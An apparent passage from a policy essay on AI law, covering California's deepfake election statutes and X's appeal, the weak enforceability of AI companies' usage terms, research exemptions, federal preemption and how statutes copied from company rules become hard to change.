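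*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) defends the ruling with examples of how hard the law would be to apply. In one, the Harris campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance seeming to admit in a speech that Republicans are anti-union. He said the words, but the clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". A moderator would have to decide within days whether the cut made the clip a fake. The district court found that at least 866 people counted as candidates for 2026, and that platforms would probably delete too much to stay safe.

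X had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its owner, Elon Musk, had reposted the Kohls video. But the company is right that it can be unlawful for California to order a deletion that X could lawfully choose to make. X may remove any deepfake under its own rules, and Section 230 protects it when it does.

California appealed and in January 2026 asked the appeals court to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The issues X presents in its brief concern only that law. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

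### How the policies have performed

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most AI companies' rules are enforceable in court, though a legislature might copy one because it seems to work in practice. A copyright licence gives someone permission to do what copyright would otherwise prevent. If nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights or outputs, there may be nothing to license. The weights are numbers produced by an automatic process, and courts may regard them as purely functional. The outputs usually have no human author.

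A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law may override a contract that tries to recreate copyright where none exists. The developer would also struggle to enforce its terms against people who never agreed to them, such as a stranger who reposts a fake news story that a customer generated with the model. According to Henderson and Lemley, as of 2025 developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce these terms.

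This is strong evidence that the terms are legally untested, but weaker evidence that they have no effect. Klyman expects companies to comply because their lawyers avoid risk, and most individuals never wanted to make anything the terms forbid. A developer can also close a user's account without going to court, although the user can open another. The terms are weakest for models that people can download, because the developer has no account to close.

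Lawmakers have nevertheless begun to rely on these licences. California's AI Transparency Act makes large providers contractually require licensees to keep the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. A provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the model was downloaded, the provider could be revoking a permission that the user may not have needed. Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes than "private fiat" distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones.

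A copied clause would also lack the judicial interpretation that a state can draw on when it copies another state's statute. Newman and Sawicki found that 51% of the AI terms they studied require arbitration and 47% bar class actions. A broader survey of online terms found higher shares, 66% and 65%, but a substantial majority of the AI terms also send disputes to the provider's home courts and cap damages. Few customers will sue under these conditions, so judges will rarely get to decide what a phrase like "misleading claims" means.

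#### Safety researchers

Broad bans can also stop people from finding out whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will write emails that trick pensioners into revealing their passwords. She has to ask it for such emails, as a fraudster would. The developer may then close her account, and she may lose months of work.

Klyman cites a 2024 study in which Shayne Longpre and co-authors examined seven major developers with use policies and found that none gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Longpre's team proposed a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith. The study covered only what the policies promised, so it can't show how much research they prevented, but researchers who fear losing access have a reason to pick safer subjects.

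Social media companies have gone further and sued. X sued two nonprofits that had collected posts to study hate speech on its platform, claiming in part that they had broken its terms. Appeal judges seemed sceptical at a hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The case shows that a company may use its terms against its critics, though it concerns a platform's rules on data collection rather than a ban on using a model.

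Omitting a research exception would be worse in a statute than in a company's policy. A researcher who risks losing her account under OpenAI's terms could risk a fine or a criminal record under a state law with the same wording. A company can forgive researchers case by case, but a legislature has to write the exception into the law, because a researcher can't safely begin work on the hope that a prosecutor will be reasonable.

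#### Little data on enforcement

The most useful evidence would be figures on how often companies enforce each ban, how often they make mistakes and what users do next. Companies publish very little of this, so a legislator who wants to know whether a ban has worked usually has to rely on the company's own account. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The 2025 index changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive. It found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use.

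### How a rule becomes hard to change

Companies revise their policies far more often than legislatures amend their laws. OpenAI's changelog has averaged about one entry every five months since February 2021. The EU AI Act, by contrast, became law in June 2024 and had its first major amendment in July 2026, through the Digital Omnibus. In most of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied, the provider alone may change anything at any time.

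The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a changelog entry may change only the wording, while a single amendment to a statute can alter dozens of duties. Legislators can also move quickly. California strengthened its chatbot rules nine months after SB 243 took effect.

Section 230 is a better warning of how long early rules can last. Congress passed it in 1996, when websites were mostly text, and has cut it back substantially only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. In 2025, it still determined whether California could make platforms remove AI-generated videos. People disagree about whether that is good, but Congress wasn't considering how to treat cloned voices when it passed the law.

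#### Copying between states

When one state copies another's law, it also copies any mistakes. If a dozen states adopted AB 2839's oversized label and a study then found that a small symbol informs viewers just as well, each legislature would have to amend its own law. Until then, companies would follow the strictest version, since a video posted in Nevada can also be seen in California.

The problem is still fairly small. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) counted 276 state laws on AI from 2023 to 2025, but only 33, from 12 states, set specific rules for developers or users of AI systems. Many of the others fund research or training. Hayden finds similar aims across the states and concludes that Americans increasingly agree on how to govern AI.

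Similar state laws may well reflect real agreement on broad aims, since most people in any state would like chatbots not to encourage suicide. But similar laws can also come from one source, as the facial recognition bills of 2020 did, which makes the text look more popular than it is. A legislator who proposes changing a clause will then hear that everyone else already has it.

#### Federal override

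Congress can replace state laws with a single federal law, which is called preemption. This can remove a bad rule from every state that copied it in a single vote. But it can also make the federal rule very hard to correct, because states can no longer try anything different.

The White House has pushed for a broad federal override of state AI laws. Two attempts in Congress failed in 2025, and in March 2026 the administration published a framework that favoured rules "minimally burdensome" to AI companies. The administration argues that companies can't cope with different laws in fifty states. Hayden answers that few of the laws regulate companies directly, though the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden, since one demanding law in California can affect the whole country. He accepts a federal standard but prefers drafts such as Senator Marsha Blackburn's, which would let states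 protect children and consumers more strongly.

That approach reduces the risk of lock-in, because a state can still make up for a federal rule that turns out too weak. It doesn't help if the federal rule is too strict. An override that expires after a few years, like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would force Congress to reconsider the rule.

#### Money already spent

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it even if they once opposed it. Suppose advertising firms had rebuilt their templates and hired reviewers to meet California's labelling rule. Switching to a cheaper label would save them little, since they had already spent the money, and it would let new competitors enter more cheaply. Officials, auditors and software sellers whose income depends on the rule would also have reasons to keep it.

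Good figures on AI compliance costs are scarce, so the argument rests more on incentives than on measurement. Some recent changes to AI laws fit it. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, and in a 2025 special session legislators failed to rewrite the law but postponed it until June 30, 2026. New York rewrote its RAISE Act, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems. All these changes came before companies had to comply, when a delay could still save them money. But companies also lobby hardest just before a deadline, and that alone could explain the timing.

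Newman and Sawicki warn of an earlier kind of lock-in, in which private terms settle legal questions before courts or legislatures reach them. They predict that correction is then "unlikely", but the industry is young, and they studied what the terms contain, not how the law has developed under them. They recommend that lawmakers void the most one-sided terms and penalise companies for using too many of them, since an invalid clause can still frighten a customer who doesn't know it is invalid.

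### The case for copying a tested rule

Companies learn from seeing their rules in use, and a legislature can benefit by waiting for them to correct their mistakes. A state that had copied Anthropic's original ban on political campaigning, for example, would have banned an ordinary candidate's leaflets, while a state that waited could have copied the narrower rule that replaced the ban.

Some company rules are more precise than most legislation. AI21 Labs forbade customers to post its models' text automatically on any public website where more than 100 people might see it, unless a person was involved. Someone can check whether a program posts by itself and roughly how many people can see the page. The number is arbitrary in the same way that a speed limit is. A statute could use the same structure, with an exception for posts such as weather warnings.

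The difficulty of changing a statute can be its main advantage for the people it protects. A company can drop a ban overnight, as OpenAI did with military uses in 2024, whereas a legislature has to repeal a statute in public and by a vote. Fuller's objection to constantly changing rules also supports this argument.

How long a rule should last therefore depends on why it exists. A ban on sending voters to the wrong polling place will make sense however good the models become. A rule that a person must review every automated decision rests partly on how often today's models make mistakes, so its burden may eventually outweigh its benefit. Legislators can give the second kind of rule an expiry date or, as California did in SB 53, have an agency recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

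Expiry dates have their own drawback, because they give opponents a regular chance to end a useful law by doing nothing. Opponents don't always succeed. California's 2019 law on deceptive videos of candidates was due to expire at the start of 2023, but the legislature voted to keep it until 2027.
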